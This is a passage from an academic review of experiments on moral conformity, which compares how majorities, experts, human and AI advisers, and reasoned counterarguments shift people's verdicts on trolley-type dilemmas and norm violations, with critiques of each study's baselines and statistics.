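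*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a later study, used a statistical model to separate the possible causes. It found that groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but no less weight to moral rules. This supports the claim that groups are more utilitarian and counts against the idea that they are less troubled by breaking rules.

Who takes part in a discussion may also matter. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, found that people who were highly confident in moderate opinions were important in resolving disagreements. A group of confederates who all give the same scripted answer has no such mediators.

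### A single objector

Campbell and Fairey, whose work Bond discusses, argue that disagreement between two people, where neither is outnumbered, is too common to carry any stigma and so creates little normative pressure. The informational influence could still be considerable, because the first person to disagree provides most of the information and later ones largely repeat it. In their dot-estimation experiment, a single opponent made the most difference when participants saw the dots poorly and the opponent's answer was fairly close to the truth. When participants saw the dots well and the answer was far off, the larger increase came between one opponent and three. By analogy, one objector should have more influence on a close moral call than on a clear case.

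The four experiments with one opponent in Bond's collection fit this account loosely. In the two where people met face to face, Bond found no sign of conformity after adjusting for other differences. In the two that used booths, the effects were 0.61 standard deviations with public answers and 0.40 with private ones, compared with averages of 0.99 for three opponents. These figures are very rough because there were so few experiments.

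We can only extrapolate how much a single opponent would change people's moral verdicts. The four confederates on Zoom changed about 17% of the answers they could have changed. In Asch's data, one opponent produced about a tenth as many errors as four, which would reduce the 17% to just under 2%. Tanford and Penrod's curve would reduce it to 4%, Latané's to 9% and Mullen's to 11%. These estimates are for a stranger who states a verdict once, without arguing, whereas a user may repeat an objection or give reasons for it. But if the user only says "I disagree", 17% is probably too high a baseline, and it would make a model that changes its verdicts too easily look about as steady as a person.

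## Experts, advisers and arguments

A user who disagrees with a model's moral verdict may add that she teaches ethics, or explain what she thinks the model has overlooked. Either addition makes it harder to say whether the model is at fault if it gives in. In a dispute about the length of a line, it makes sense to believe the person with a ruler, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a similar advantage on moral questions. A good explanation can justify a change of mind no matter who gives it.

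### Taking someone's word for it

Matheson (2017), in *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, describes deference as coming to believe something merely because someone else believes it. We often do this with ordinary facts. As Brick (2024) notes in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, believing a friend who says it is raining seems just as good as looking out of the window. But some philosophers think it is bad to believe that eating meat is wrong simply because a friend says so.

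One explanation is that nobody can tell who the moral experts are, since they have no accreditation and people disagree so much about ethics. Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that this is not enough, because the same doubts apply to our own moral judgment, which we still think it important to use. Her own explanation is that being virtuous takes understanding as well as correct answers. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it and recognise the same wrong in a new case. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

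Even critics of deference allow exceptions. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who firmly opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women tell him that a man is sexist, Peter often can't see why, but Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. Hills agrees that people with poor judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects all the main explanations of what is wrong with deference, including the one based on understanding, but still defends moderate suspicion of it. The dispute is about accepting someone's bare word. Hills sees nothing wrong with taking moral advice after critically assessing it.

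### Whether philosophers have steadier verdicts

The case for deferring to ethicists would be stronger if irrelevant details affected their verdicts less than other people's. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that changing the order of hypothetical cases altered philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. They then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), questioning 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

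Respondents judged two ways to save five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it kills one person. The other was to push a hiker into its path. The share who rated the two acts as equally good or bad was 24% when the switch case came first and 45% when the push came first, mostly because respondents then judged the switch more harshly. Philosophers were no less affected than everyone else. Among professors specialising in ethics, some of whom read about a trapdoor instead of a push, the share rose from 26% to 56%. Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. Later studies have confirmed the result, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily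 Nous.

These results don't show conformity, because nobody told the philosophers what others thought. But they make a philosophy credential a weaker reason to accept someone's verdict on a trolley problem, though it may still be a good reason to listen to their arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an earlier study in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better than other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence.

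### A majority against an expert

People give weight to experts on moral questions, though perhaps no more than they give to a majority. *The Comparative Influence of Majority and Expert Opinion* (Moore, 1921) reports an experiment in which 95 people read 18 pairs of character traits, such as disloyalty to friends and cheating in an examination, and marked the more offensive one in each pair. Two days later they judged the same pairs again with no pressure. After two and a half months Moore had them judge the pairs again, and two days after that he repeated the question while telling them which trait the majority had chosen. Another two days later he told them what an expert thought. He did the same with pairs of ungrammatical expressions and musical chords.

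The percentages under pressure show how often people switched to the verdict of the majority or the expert, out of all the times they could have done so. The last two columns apply the usual correction.

| Judgment | No pressure | Towards majority | Towards expert | Corrected, majority | Corrected, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More offensive trait | 10.3% | 50.1% | 47.8% | 44% | 42% |
| More offensive expression | 13.5% | 62.2% | 48.0% | 56% | 40% |
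| Preferred chords | 25.1% | 48.2% | 46.2% | 31% | 28% |

Moore found that people reversed moral verdicts towards the majority at five times the chance rate and musical ones at twice the chance rate, and concluded that people are two and a half times as individualistic about music as about morals. But those ratios depend mostly on how often people reverse their verdicts unprompted. After correction for unprompted reversals, the majority changed 44% of moral verdicts and 31% of musical ones, a much smaller difference.

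The design is better than many later ones, because the same people answered the same questions after the same two-day gap, with and without a majority. It still probably overstates the majority's influence, because the 10.3% reversal rate without a majority covers everyone, and the people a majority contradicts may reverse more often anyway. If those people would have reversed 25% of the time without a majority, the corrected figure falls from 44% to 33%. The expert's figure is harder to trust, because everyone had heard from the majority two days earlier. The expert agreed with the majority on about half of the pairs, and on those pairs, participants who had already switched to the majority's choice would also seem to have followed the expert.

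### The adviser's credentials and record

More recently, researchers have varied who gives the advice while keeping its wording the same. In the first study of *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 189 people in the UK considered six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to someone online for $300. Before answering, they read four sentences of advice written by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. On a 100-point slider between the selfish option and the generous one, those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice.

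Participants in Landes and colleagues' study rated the philosopher as more reliable, but his advice did not have significantly more influence. The study had so few participants that its estimate of the difference in influence between the advisers was uncertain by about 11 points either way, nearly as much as the effect of the advice itself. The results fit a wider pattern of people distrusting AI advisers without ignoring them. Four studies with over 2,600 participants, summarised in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, also found that people trust human moral advisers more.

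In their second study, 490 people gave a verdict on a dilemma and then tried out "AdviceAI" with questions of their own. For some of them it gave useful answers. For others it gave nonsense. One person who asked about lazy teammates got a recommendation of daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then read its advice on the original dilemma and answered again. According to the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved answers by about 18 points whichever record AdviceAI had. Generous advice moved them by 6 points after useful answers and 11 after nonsense, a difference that could easily be chance. So people had a much lower opinion of the nonsensical adviser but followed it just as far. (The 18 points may be higher than usual, since Landes and colleagues chose two dilemmas on which the advice had worked well in the first study.)

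Moore compared an expert with a majority, and Landes and colleagues compared a philosopher with a machine. Neither experiment shows how much more one person's disagreement changes moral judgments when that person is an expert. In a direct test, researchers would attribute the same moral opinion to an expert for some participants and to an ordinary person for others.

### Advice with and without reasons

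Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether advice has more influence when it comes with reasons. The 1,269 participants, from an American online panel, read advice about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and then judged the footbridge case. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and for some participants they removed the supporting arguments. The table shows the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

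| Adviser | Reasons given | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Giving reasons for the advice made no significant difference, even though participants found the advice more plausible with them. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma distressing and take any advice as an easy way out. They also conclude that ChatGPT had about as much influence as the moral advisor, but their evidence for this is weaker. The gap between the last two columns averages 58 points for the moral advisor and about 49 for ChatGPT, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They tested each direction of advice separately and so could have missed this difference.

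The advice had a large effect. No group judged the case without advice, but in other research most people refuse to push the stranger. If fewer than half of these participants would have approved without advice, the advice to sacrifice one person turned at least 40% of would-be refusals into approvals in every row. The four confederates on Zoom changed about 17%.

The 40% figure may not be typical. Krügel and colleagues chose the footbridge case because advice had previously had a surprisingly strong influence on judgments about it. Their participants had not committed to a verdict before receiving the advice. The analysis also excluded anyone who could not later say who had advised them and what the advice was. It includes 681 people advised to sacrifice one person and 588 advised not to, an imbalance that is unlikely to be due to chance if the researchers assigned equal numbers. The exclusions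 may therefore have removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

Landes and colleagues' third study also found that reasons made advice little more persuasive. All 663 participants gave a verdict, used a helpful version of AdviceAI, and then received selfish advice about the original dilemma. The advice was either a bare recommendation or a recommendation with sensible reasons, a neutral summary of the dilemma, or absurd reasons. One absurd reason was that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons moved them about 10. Absurd reasons moved them 7 points in the opposite direction.

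Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". The absurd version backfired, which they had not predicted, but this supports their claim that people stop deferring when a recommendation seems too poor. The evidence is weaker that people defer equally to any recommendation that seems good enough. The 3-point advantage for sensible reasons was not significant, but judging by the reported statistics, the true advantage could be anything from zero to about 7 points, and 7 points would double the effect of the bare recommendation. Participants also already knew why a seller might prefer $300 to $200, so the sensible reasons told them little that was new.

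After testing bare counts of strangers' opinions, Kelly and colleagues ran a second study that paired each count with a comment. About 500 people rated the dog story, and about 500 others rated the lifeboat story. An emotional comment on the lifeboat story was "Those barbaric passengers committed a horrible murder!" A reasoned one was that the passengers had no right to judge who gets thrown off, and that taking a life is never okay. The conformity index in the last two columns below is how far ratings moved, on average, towards the stated opinion on the 0-to-10 scale. For the bare counts in the first study, the equivalent figure is half the gap between the average ratings under the two opposing counts.

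| Story | Bare count | Count and emotional comment | Count and reasoned comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Lifeboat | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

Reasoned comments were significantly more effective than emotional ones in both stories, though only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that reasons persuade. But the effect of bare counts falls between the two, so the emotional comments may have put people off as much as the reasoned ones persuaded them. Ratings of the comments fit this second reading, since people rated the emotional comments as much more emotional than the reasoned ones (5.67 against 4.20 on a seven-point scale) but only somewhat less rational (4.13 against 4.71). The comparison with bare counts is rough, because it uses different participants and slightly different counts. The advantage of reasoned comments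 over bare counts is also small enough to be due to chance.

### Six people or a synthetic voice

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas. One group answered with no outside influence. Another joined a video call with six confederates and answered fifth. A third heard a robotic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings. For a fourth group, the voice also gave a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the voice gave answers that the researchers expected participants to reject. Participants answered aloud, then wrote their answer on an individual form.

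In the video-call group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. The figure was 2.6% with the voice that gave reasons and 0.8% with the voice that did not. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain the 56%, since the other groups almost never contradicted themselves. This is the most direct evidence yet that people publicly endorse moral verdicts they don't hold. It also suggests normative influence can be much stronger than the 17% on the Polish Zoom calls implied. The private form may have increased the mismatch, because people could agree with the group aloud and still record their real opinion. However, Venerina and colleagues don't report how often the spoken answers matched the confederates', so the 56% is not a conformity rate.

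The researchers interviewed 20 people from each of the three groups under pressure. One participant on the video call spoke of "fear of judgement" and "some kind of social punishment". A participant who had heard the AI voice give no reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" Those who had heard it give reasons tended to describe the AI as a guide and said the final decision had been their own.

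Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human group does, and more than an AI that gives none. Their measure makes this hard to check. They scored how far each person's answers deviated from a set of "predicted" answers and treated a low score as high conformity. The scores were 1.12 for people facing the human group, 1.23 for those facing the AI with reasons and 1.56 for those facing the AI without. But they say they derived the predicted answers from participants under no pressure, and in that case a low score should mean that people resisted. The conclusion follows only if the predicted answers were in fact the ones the human group and the AI gave.

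The researchers also claim that participants who heard reasons "genuinely updated" their judgments, because their spoken and written answers agreed. But the answers agreed even more often when the AI gave no reasons and, by the researchers' own account, had little influence. People who don't mind contradicting a machine have no need to hide their opinion from it, so their answers would agree whether or not it had persuaded them. To show that participants had changed their minds, the researchers would need to ask for their verdicts before the AI spoke.

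### Arguing against a verdict already given

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, did ask participants for their own judgment before showing them an argument. They tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan on the footbridge and switch cases. Participants rated the act on a six-point scale with no neutral option. The experimenter then reminded them of their verdict and played a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against it from five perspectives. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the act again.

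32% of participants reversed their verdict on the switch case, and 37% did on the footbridge case. Tamura and colleagues had predicted more reversals on the switch case because they thought people judge it by weighing harms and benefits, but reject pushing a man off the footbridge because the idea upsets them. The footbridge case had more reversals instead, though the difference was not significant.

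Older adults reversed somewhat more often than younger adults (39% against 23% on the switch case and 41% against 32% on the footbridge case), but the overall difference fell just short of significance (*p* = .08). Among older adults, those who reversed on the footbridge case had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. Age itself may not explain the difference between the groups, because only 12% of the older participants had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the younger ones. General trust in AI and experience of using it did not predict who reversed. As with unprompted reversals, people often changed verdicts that had been close calls. Those who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse on both cases, and those with less confidence in their first verdict were more likely to reverse on the switch case.

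No group heard the same counterarguments from a person, so we can't tell whether it mattered that a machine produced them. There was also no group that answered twice without hearing an argument, so we have to estimate how many verdicts would have changed anyway. The argument probably changed between 15% and 32% of the verdicts that would otherwise have stayed the same on the switch case, and between 21% and 37% on the footbridge case. The upper figures assume that no verdicts would have changed without the argument, and the lower ones assume that 20% would have, which is the rough estimate for a yes-or-no question repeated after a week. That 20% is almost certainly too high here, because these participants answered twice in one sitting and the experimenter had just reminded them of their first answer. Some participants may also have taken the experimenter's challenge as a hint that they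 should reconsider.

### When giving way is not conformity

Bare objections, objections from an authority and objections with reasons each need their own baseline, and the human evidence for them is uneven. The nearest evidence for how people respond when one person says "I disagree" with their verdict is the unexplained recommendation from AdviceAI, which came from a machine and shifted answers on a slider by 7 points. Moore reports how often people reversed their verdicts after hearing an expert's bare opinion, but his participants had already heard from a majority. Tamura and colleagues report reversal rates for a reasoned objection, but it also came from a machine.

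The reasoned objection also raises a problem of definition, since only a change caused by other people's judgments counts as moral conformity. Suppose you say that it is fine to sell the laptop online, and a friend replies that you have forgotten your promise to your uncle. If you change your verdict because of the promise, your friend's opinion played no part, since a note in your diary would have changed it just as readily. Scoring this as conformity would penalize people for considering relevant facts and give the best score to someone who never listened to anybody. Asch avoided the problem by telling his confederates not to argue.

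Most objections combine a verdict with a reason, and either could change someone's mind. An experimenter could separate the two by giving some participants the argument alone, without anyone endorsing it, and others the same argument from someone who disagrees with them. If *r* is the share who switch after the argument alone and *f* is the share who switch when a person also disagrees, the part due to the person's opinion is (*f* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). With invented figures of 25% for *r* and 35% for *f*, that is 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13%. This is the usual correction with *r* in place of the retest reversal rate, since *r* already includes people who would have reversed anyway.

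None of the experiments on advice or counterarguments included such a group. The 32% and 37% from Japan therefore mix persuasion with conformity in unknown proportions, and only the conformity would be comparable with Asch's figure. Researchers should also include bad arguments, because a reason doesn't have to be good to change someone's mind. If people give way as often to bad arguments as to good ones, the quality of the reasons can't be what moves them. Landes and colleagues' participants passed an easy version of this test when they moved away from the advice about sentient laptops. A wrong argument that sounds sensible would be a harder test.

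## Which moral questions people yield on

The same group pressure can change many people's answers to one moral question and hardly anyone's to another. In the Polish study of character judgments, 60 of the 103 students changed their verdict on one breach of social norms, and only seven did on another. Psychologists have tried to explain such gaps by looking at whether the majority defends a rule or a better outcome, how directly someone causes the harm, which area of morality the question involves, and how strongly people feel about it. Few of these explanations have fully held up in a second test.

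### Deontological and utilitarian majorities

In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) reported that people conform to deontological majorities but not to utilitarian ones, which they call consequentialist. Participants judged ten dilemmas after reading what percentage of other people had supposedly chosen each answer. The majority was deontological on all ten dilemmas for some participants and utilitarian on all ten for others. Fedorov's *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity* (2024) reports that Bostyn and Roets ran two experiments, the first with 91 participants, 75 of them women, and the second with 392 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

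Bostyn and Roets explain the asymmetry by reputation. People who refuse to sacrifice anyone tend to seem trustworthy, while people who accept the sacrifice can seem to lack empathy and moral character. As Fedorov describes the explanation, participants trust a deontological majority more and are therefore readier to agree with it. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, describe it as a strategic shift away from utilitarian answers. A strategic shift makes most sense if somebody is watching, and people who read percentages and fill in a questionnaire have hardly any audience. The finding that observers make people more deontological has also failed to replicate. Trust in the majority doesn't require an audience, but it would only make utilitarian majorities less influential, and there is no obvious reason why it should make them powerless.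 (A later paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, describes the result more mildly, as "less conformity" to utilitarian majorities.)

Fedorov's first two experiments, with 72 and 130 Russian participants, found the opposite asymmetry. Participants answered yes or no to 18 dilemmas in an online form, where yes was the utilitarian answer. For 12 of them, one group read that 75% to 85% of people had said yes, and another read that 75% to 85% had said no. For the other six, both groups saw a roughly even split, to make the majorities less suspicious. A control group saw no percentages. In both experiments, participants who saw a utilitarian majority gave significantly more utilitarian answers than the control group, but those who saw a deontological majority did not differ significantly from it.

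When Fedorov combined the two samples, participants facing a utilitarian majority gave 1.08 more utilitarian answers out of 12, and those facing a deontological majority gave 0.31 fewer. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two effects may not differ in size. The gap between them is 0.77 answers, with a margin of error of about 1.3 either way, based on the published standard errors and assuming groups of similar size.

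Fedorov also points out that the deontological majority had fewer answers it could change. The median participant gave only four utilitarian answers out of 12, which left about four answers for a deontological majority to change and about eight for a utilitarian one. Dividing each effect by the number of answers open to change gives corrected rates of very roughly 8% for the deontological majority and 14% for the utilitarian one. This correction reduces the ratio between the two effects from more than three to less than two.

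### Attempts to remove the asymmetry

Fedorov designed a third experiment, with 143 participants, so that both utilitarian and deontological majorities had room to change people's answers. He checked how 50 people in the control group had answered 27 dilemmas, then set the majority against the more popular answer. Each person in the experimental group saw nine utilitarian majorities, nine deontological ones and nine roughly even splits. The asymmetry between the two kinds of majority disappeared. When the dilemmas were analyzed individually, the effect was significant for five of the nine with a utilitarian majority, six of the nine with a deontological majority and none of those with an even split.

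This design has a weakness, because 50 of the 70 people in the final control group had also given the answers that determined the direction of pressure. If chance had made an answer unusually popular among them, the experimental group would have seemed to move away from it even without pressure. But Fedorov later gave the same dilemmas to another 50 people, in the order the experimental group had seen them and with no percentages. Their answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any dilemma, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

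Women in the third experiment responded about half as strongly as men to utilitarian majorities, and Fedorov suggests that this could explain why Bostyn and Roets, whose first sample was mostly women, found no effect of such majorities. This explanation is weak because the sex difference was barely significant (*p* = .042) and appeared only in dilemmas about what somebody else should do. Fedorov's first two experiments found no such difference, and neither did *Moral Conformity under Different Forms of Virtual Pressure*. Women also made up just under half of Bostyn and Roets's second sample, not most of it.

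Hennig and Rebholz did reproduce the original asymmetry. In *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* (2022), they planned to give Bostyn and Roets's ten dilemmas to 720 British adults, half of them women. They report results for two sets of participants in the abstract of a conference talk that was later marked as withdrawn. In the first set, of 242 people, deontological majorities reduced the number of utilitarian answers compared with a control group that saw no majority, while utilitarian majorities had no effect. In the second set, 483 people gave a verdict before seeing the majority and again afterwards. When the analysis accounted for the first verdicts, both kinds of majority had an effect.

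When researchers know people's first verdicts, they can separate the majority's influence from existing differences between participants, which makes small effects easier to detect. The second set was also twice as large. So utilitarian majorities may have influenced the first set too, but too weakly to detect. Alternatively, giving a first verdict may change how people react to a majority.

Hennig and Rebholz see weak support for the original account in the finding that, among people whose first verdict was utilitarian, deontological majorities made a utilitarian final verdict less likely, while utilitarian majorities had no influence. But these people already agreed with the utilitarian majorities, which could at most have stopped a few of them from changing their minds. The informative comparison is between the effect of deontological majorities on people who began as utilitarians and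 the effect of utilitarian majorities on people who began as deontologists.

Fedorov suspects that ten utilitarian majorities in a row make participants wary. Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter (2023), in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, registered a follow-up study that could help test this. They planned to show each of 389 people both kinds of majority, mixed with dilemmas that had no majority. They would then combine the data with their earlier results in a meta-analysis of whether majorities that always take the same side affect people differently from majorities that switch sides between dilemmas. They don't appear to have published the results.

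The asymmetry therefore seems real for Bostyn and Roets's procedure, but there is little reason to think it holds for moral dilemmas in general. The confederates on the Polish Zoom calls changed about 17% of the available answers in each direction, and Fedorov (2025) found no difference between directions among 252 people.

### Whether utilitarians are easier to move

Even if the two kinds of majority are equally persuasive, some people may yield more readily than others. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had participants rate decisions in trolley-like dilemmas, first alone and then after seeing other people's ratings. They tested the method on 363 people, then compared people with different moral inclinations in a second sample of 346. Those with utilitarian inclinations changed their ratings more often and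 by more than those with deontological ones.

Wolff found a similar effect in a doctoral dissertation. Participants made a decision, received advice from a human or an AI, and decided again. Advice against their first choice made them less likely to stick with that choice. In sacrificial dilemmas, the effect was stronger for utilitarian choices.

A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022), asks whether utilitarians are more conformist or whether their theory gives them a more definite way to reach an answer, as arithmetic does for people who would otherwise guess. Having a more definite method could explain why utilitarians agree with one another. It doesn't readily explain why they would change their ratings after seeing other people's, since someone who has already worked out an answer shouldn't need anyone else's.

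Another explanation is that utilitarian judgments are less stable to begin with. If the few people who accept an unpopular killing are the most likely to change their answer without social pressure, utilitarians will look more conformist even if the group influences no one. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure, separately for people who started on each side, how often they change their answer when retested without that pressure.

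### Direct and indirect harm

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues preregistered a prediction that people in the Zoom experiment would conform more on impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, but the results did not support this. They had reasoned that because people are more willing to flip a switch than to push a man off a bridge, they would also find it easier to go along with others who chose to flip it.

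The reasoning was doubtful in any case. People's willingness to act affects how many say yes when they are alone, but it needn't affect how much a group changes their answers. The reasoning also applies only to groups that recommend acting. If people are reluctant to push the man, they should find it especially easy to follow a group that refuses, so that kind of group should have more influence in personal dilemmas.

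Fedorov's third experiment tested the same distinction and added personal dilemmas rewritten in the third person, so that someone else would do the harm. The table, based on the odds Fedorov reports, shows the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the majority gave more answers on its side than a randomly chosen person from the control group, counting ties as half. If the majority had no influence, the chance would be 50%. For the even splits, the table shows the chance of giving more utilitarian answers.

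| Type of dilemma | Utilitarian majority | Deontological majority | Roughly even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 60% | 65% | 49% |
| Impersonal | 65% | 63% | 53% |
| Third person | 59% | 63% | 49% |
| All | 66% | 68% | 52% |

Both kinds of majority had a significant effect on every type of dilemma, and no type stands out. The bottom row is higher because nine answers measure a person's tendency more reliably than three. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 51% to 69%. But Fedorov and Steshova also found no significant difference between the trolley-type and factual cases in their video-call experiment, and there is no evidence that conformity depends on how directly someone causes the harm.

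### Areas of morality

The table shows the raw change rates that Bocian and colleagues found for each area of morality. It combines the two kinds of avatar in the virtual reality study. The care area covers hurting others.

| Area | Descriptions | Room | Lowest and highest in the room | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4 | 32% | 28–41% | 25% |
| Fairness | 4 | 52% | 42–62% | 33% |
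| Authority | 2 | 48% | 48–49% | 37% |
| Loyalty | 2 | 48% | 42–54% | 36% |
| Sanctity | 4 | 45% | 43–50% | 25% |
| Social norms | 4 | 36% | 7–58% | 20% |

In person, participants changed their verdicts less often on each of the four care descriptions than on any of the 12 from the other moral areas. If the moral area made no difference, the four care descriptions would have the four lowest rates only once in 1,820 times. The low rate for care therefore doesn't come from one unusual description, though the highest care description and the lowest of the others differed by only one participant.

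In virtual reality, the pattern mostly did not hold. Authority was the only area where participants changed their verdicts significantly more often than on care. The rate for sanctity, which covers behaviour people find impure or degrading, fell to the same level as the rate for care. One care description, labelled "Laugh" in the published data, produced more changes than seven of the 12 descriptions from other moral areas.

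Bocian and colleagues relate the low rate of yielding on care in person to the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that harm is central to all moral judgment. If people judge every wrong partly by asking who got hurt, they may be most confident when the answer is obvious. But the researchers did not measure how harmful participants thought the behaviour was. They chose descriptions with similar average ratings for wrongness, and raters can disagree more about one act than another even when the averages are similar. Half of them might call one act not wrong at all and the other half call it very wrong, while everybody calls a second act moderately wrong.

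Political views made no difference in the in-person study. In virtual reality, their effect appeared to depend on the type of avatar and the area of morality. For instance, conservatives changed 56% of their verdicts about disrespect for authority when they thought people controlled the avatars, and 31% when they thought AI did. Bocian and colleagues had no good explanation for why this appeared only in virtual reality. With so many combinations, some will differ by chance, and the confidence interval for this difference only just excludes zero.

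### Moral conviction

People seem to conform less when they have a strong moral conviction, meaning that they see their attitude as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. Hornsey, Majkut and colleagues reported in 2003 that people were less likely to conform, at least in some circumstances, when their attitude had a strong moral basis. According to Bocian and colleagues, *Opposing Torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) found that people with strong moral convictions against torture resisted a group more than people with weak ones. People with strong convictions may still yield, though, and other researchers cite the same experiment as evidence that groups can change people's moral opinions.

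Neither result shows that conviction itself protects people from social pressure. Experimenters can randomly decide who faces a group, but participants already have their convictions, and those with convictions also tend to be more certain, know more about the subject and have thought about it before. Someone who is sure that torture is wrong may resist because the question is moral or because they are sure.

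A conviction could also seem more protective than it is if people who hold one reverse fewer verdicts even without pressure. Suppose people with a conviction would reverse 5% of their verdicts unprompted, people without one would reverse 20%, and a group changes a fifth of the remaining verdicts in both cases. Under pressure, those with a conviction will change 24% of their verdicts (5% plus a fifth of the remaining 95%), and those without one will change 36% (20% plus a fifth of the remaining 80%). The raw rates differ by 12 points, although the group is equally influential in both cases.

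Luttrell and Togans found that moral attitudes last longer even after controlling for certainty, which gives some reason to think that moral conviction is more than certainty. But their participants weren't under pressure to change. To test resistance, researchers could compare people who are equally certain but differ in moral conviction, such as two opponents of a tax, one who thinks it unjust and one who thinks it inefficient. Better still, they could lead a random half of the participants to think about an issue in moral terms, check that this hadn't made them more certain, and then expose everyone to the same group pressure.

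Bocian and colleagues overstate their results when they write that moral convictions, which theorists have described as inflexible, are susceptible to influence. They did not measure conviction, and few people can have had deep convictions about whether a cheerleader who boos her own team is mainly a good person.

### Morals and conventions

People seem to yield more easily on conventions, such as what to wear to a funeral, than on moral rules. *Does Children's Moral Compass Waver Under Social Pressure?* (2016), by Kim, Chen and colleagues, reports an experiment with 132 preschoolers. According to Fedorov's summary, the children conformed under social pressure on visual, moral and social-conventional questions. They conformed most on the conventional questions and about equally on the moral and visual ones. Older children conformed less than younger ones.

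The students in Lisciandra's study also conformed more on social norms than on moral ones, whether they answered aloud or on a screen. In Moore's experiment, the majority swayed people's judgments of ungrammatical expressions, which break a convention of language, more than their judgments of offensive character traits.

Following the majority on a convention is often reasonable, because a convention depends on what people accept. If everyone at a school says that pupils may call teachers by their first names, they probably may, so a child who changes her answer after hearing this has learned something about the rule. If everyone says that pupils may hit one another, she learns what the other children think, but their agreement doesn't make hitting hurt any less.

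Bocian and colleagues included social norms because they expected more conformity on them, but participants in the room changed their verdicts less often on social norms than in any other area except care. They suggest that the breaches of social norms were less ambiguous than the moral ones. But the average is low largely because of the one description on which only seven people changed their minds. Without it, the rate for social norms in the room rises from 36% to 46%, about the same as for loyalty or sanctity. In virtual reality it rises only from 20% to 24%. The contradiction with the other experiments may be due to the choice of four stories.

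### Close calls

Many of these differences could arise because people yield more easily when they are close to the dividing line between two answers. Suppose people's leanings on a question follow a bell curve, and those on one side of the line say yes while the rest say no. A group then pushes everyone's leaning half a standard deviation towards yes. If people are evenly split when alone, the share saying yes rises from 50% to 69%, so the group has changed the answers of 38% of those who would have said no. If only 5% say yes when alone, far fewer people are near the line, so the same push raises the share to about 13% and changes the answers of only 8% of those who would have said no.

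The model could explain why people yield less on care, if they have clearer views about hurting others, and when they have a moral conviction, if conviction puts them further from the line. In the model, equally persuasive majorities can also shift the acceptance rate by different amounts. Suppose 30% of people accept a sacrifice when alone. A utilitarian push of half a standard deviation raises this to 49%, while an equally strong deontological push lowers it to 15%.

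| Majority | Change in the share saying yes | Share of its opponents who change |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 19 points | 27% |
| Deontological | 15 points | 49% |

A utilitarian majority appears to sway more people in percentage points, as it did in Fedorov's first two experiments, but a deontological majority appears to sway a much larger share of those who disagree with it, because people who accept an unpopular sacrifice are mostly close to changing their minds. This fits the findings of Marton-Alper and colleagues and of Wolff on how easily people with each view changed it. Fedorov's results were more lopsided than the model predicts, but the difference was well within his margin of error.

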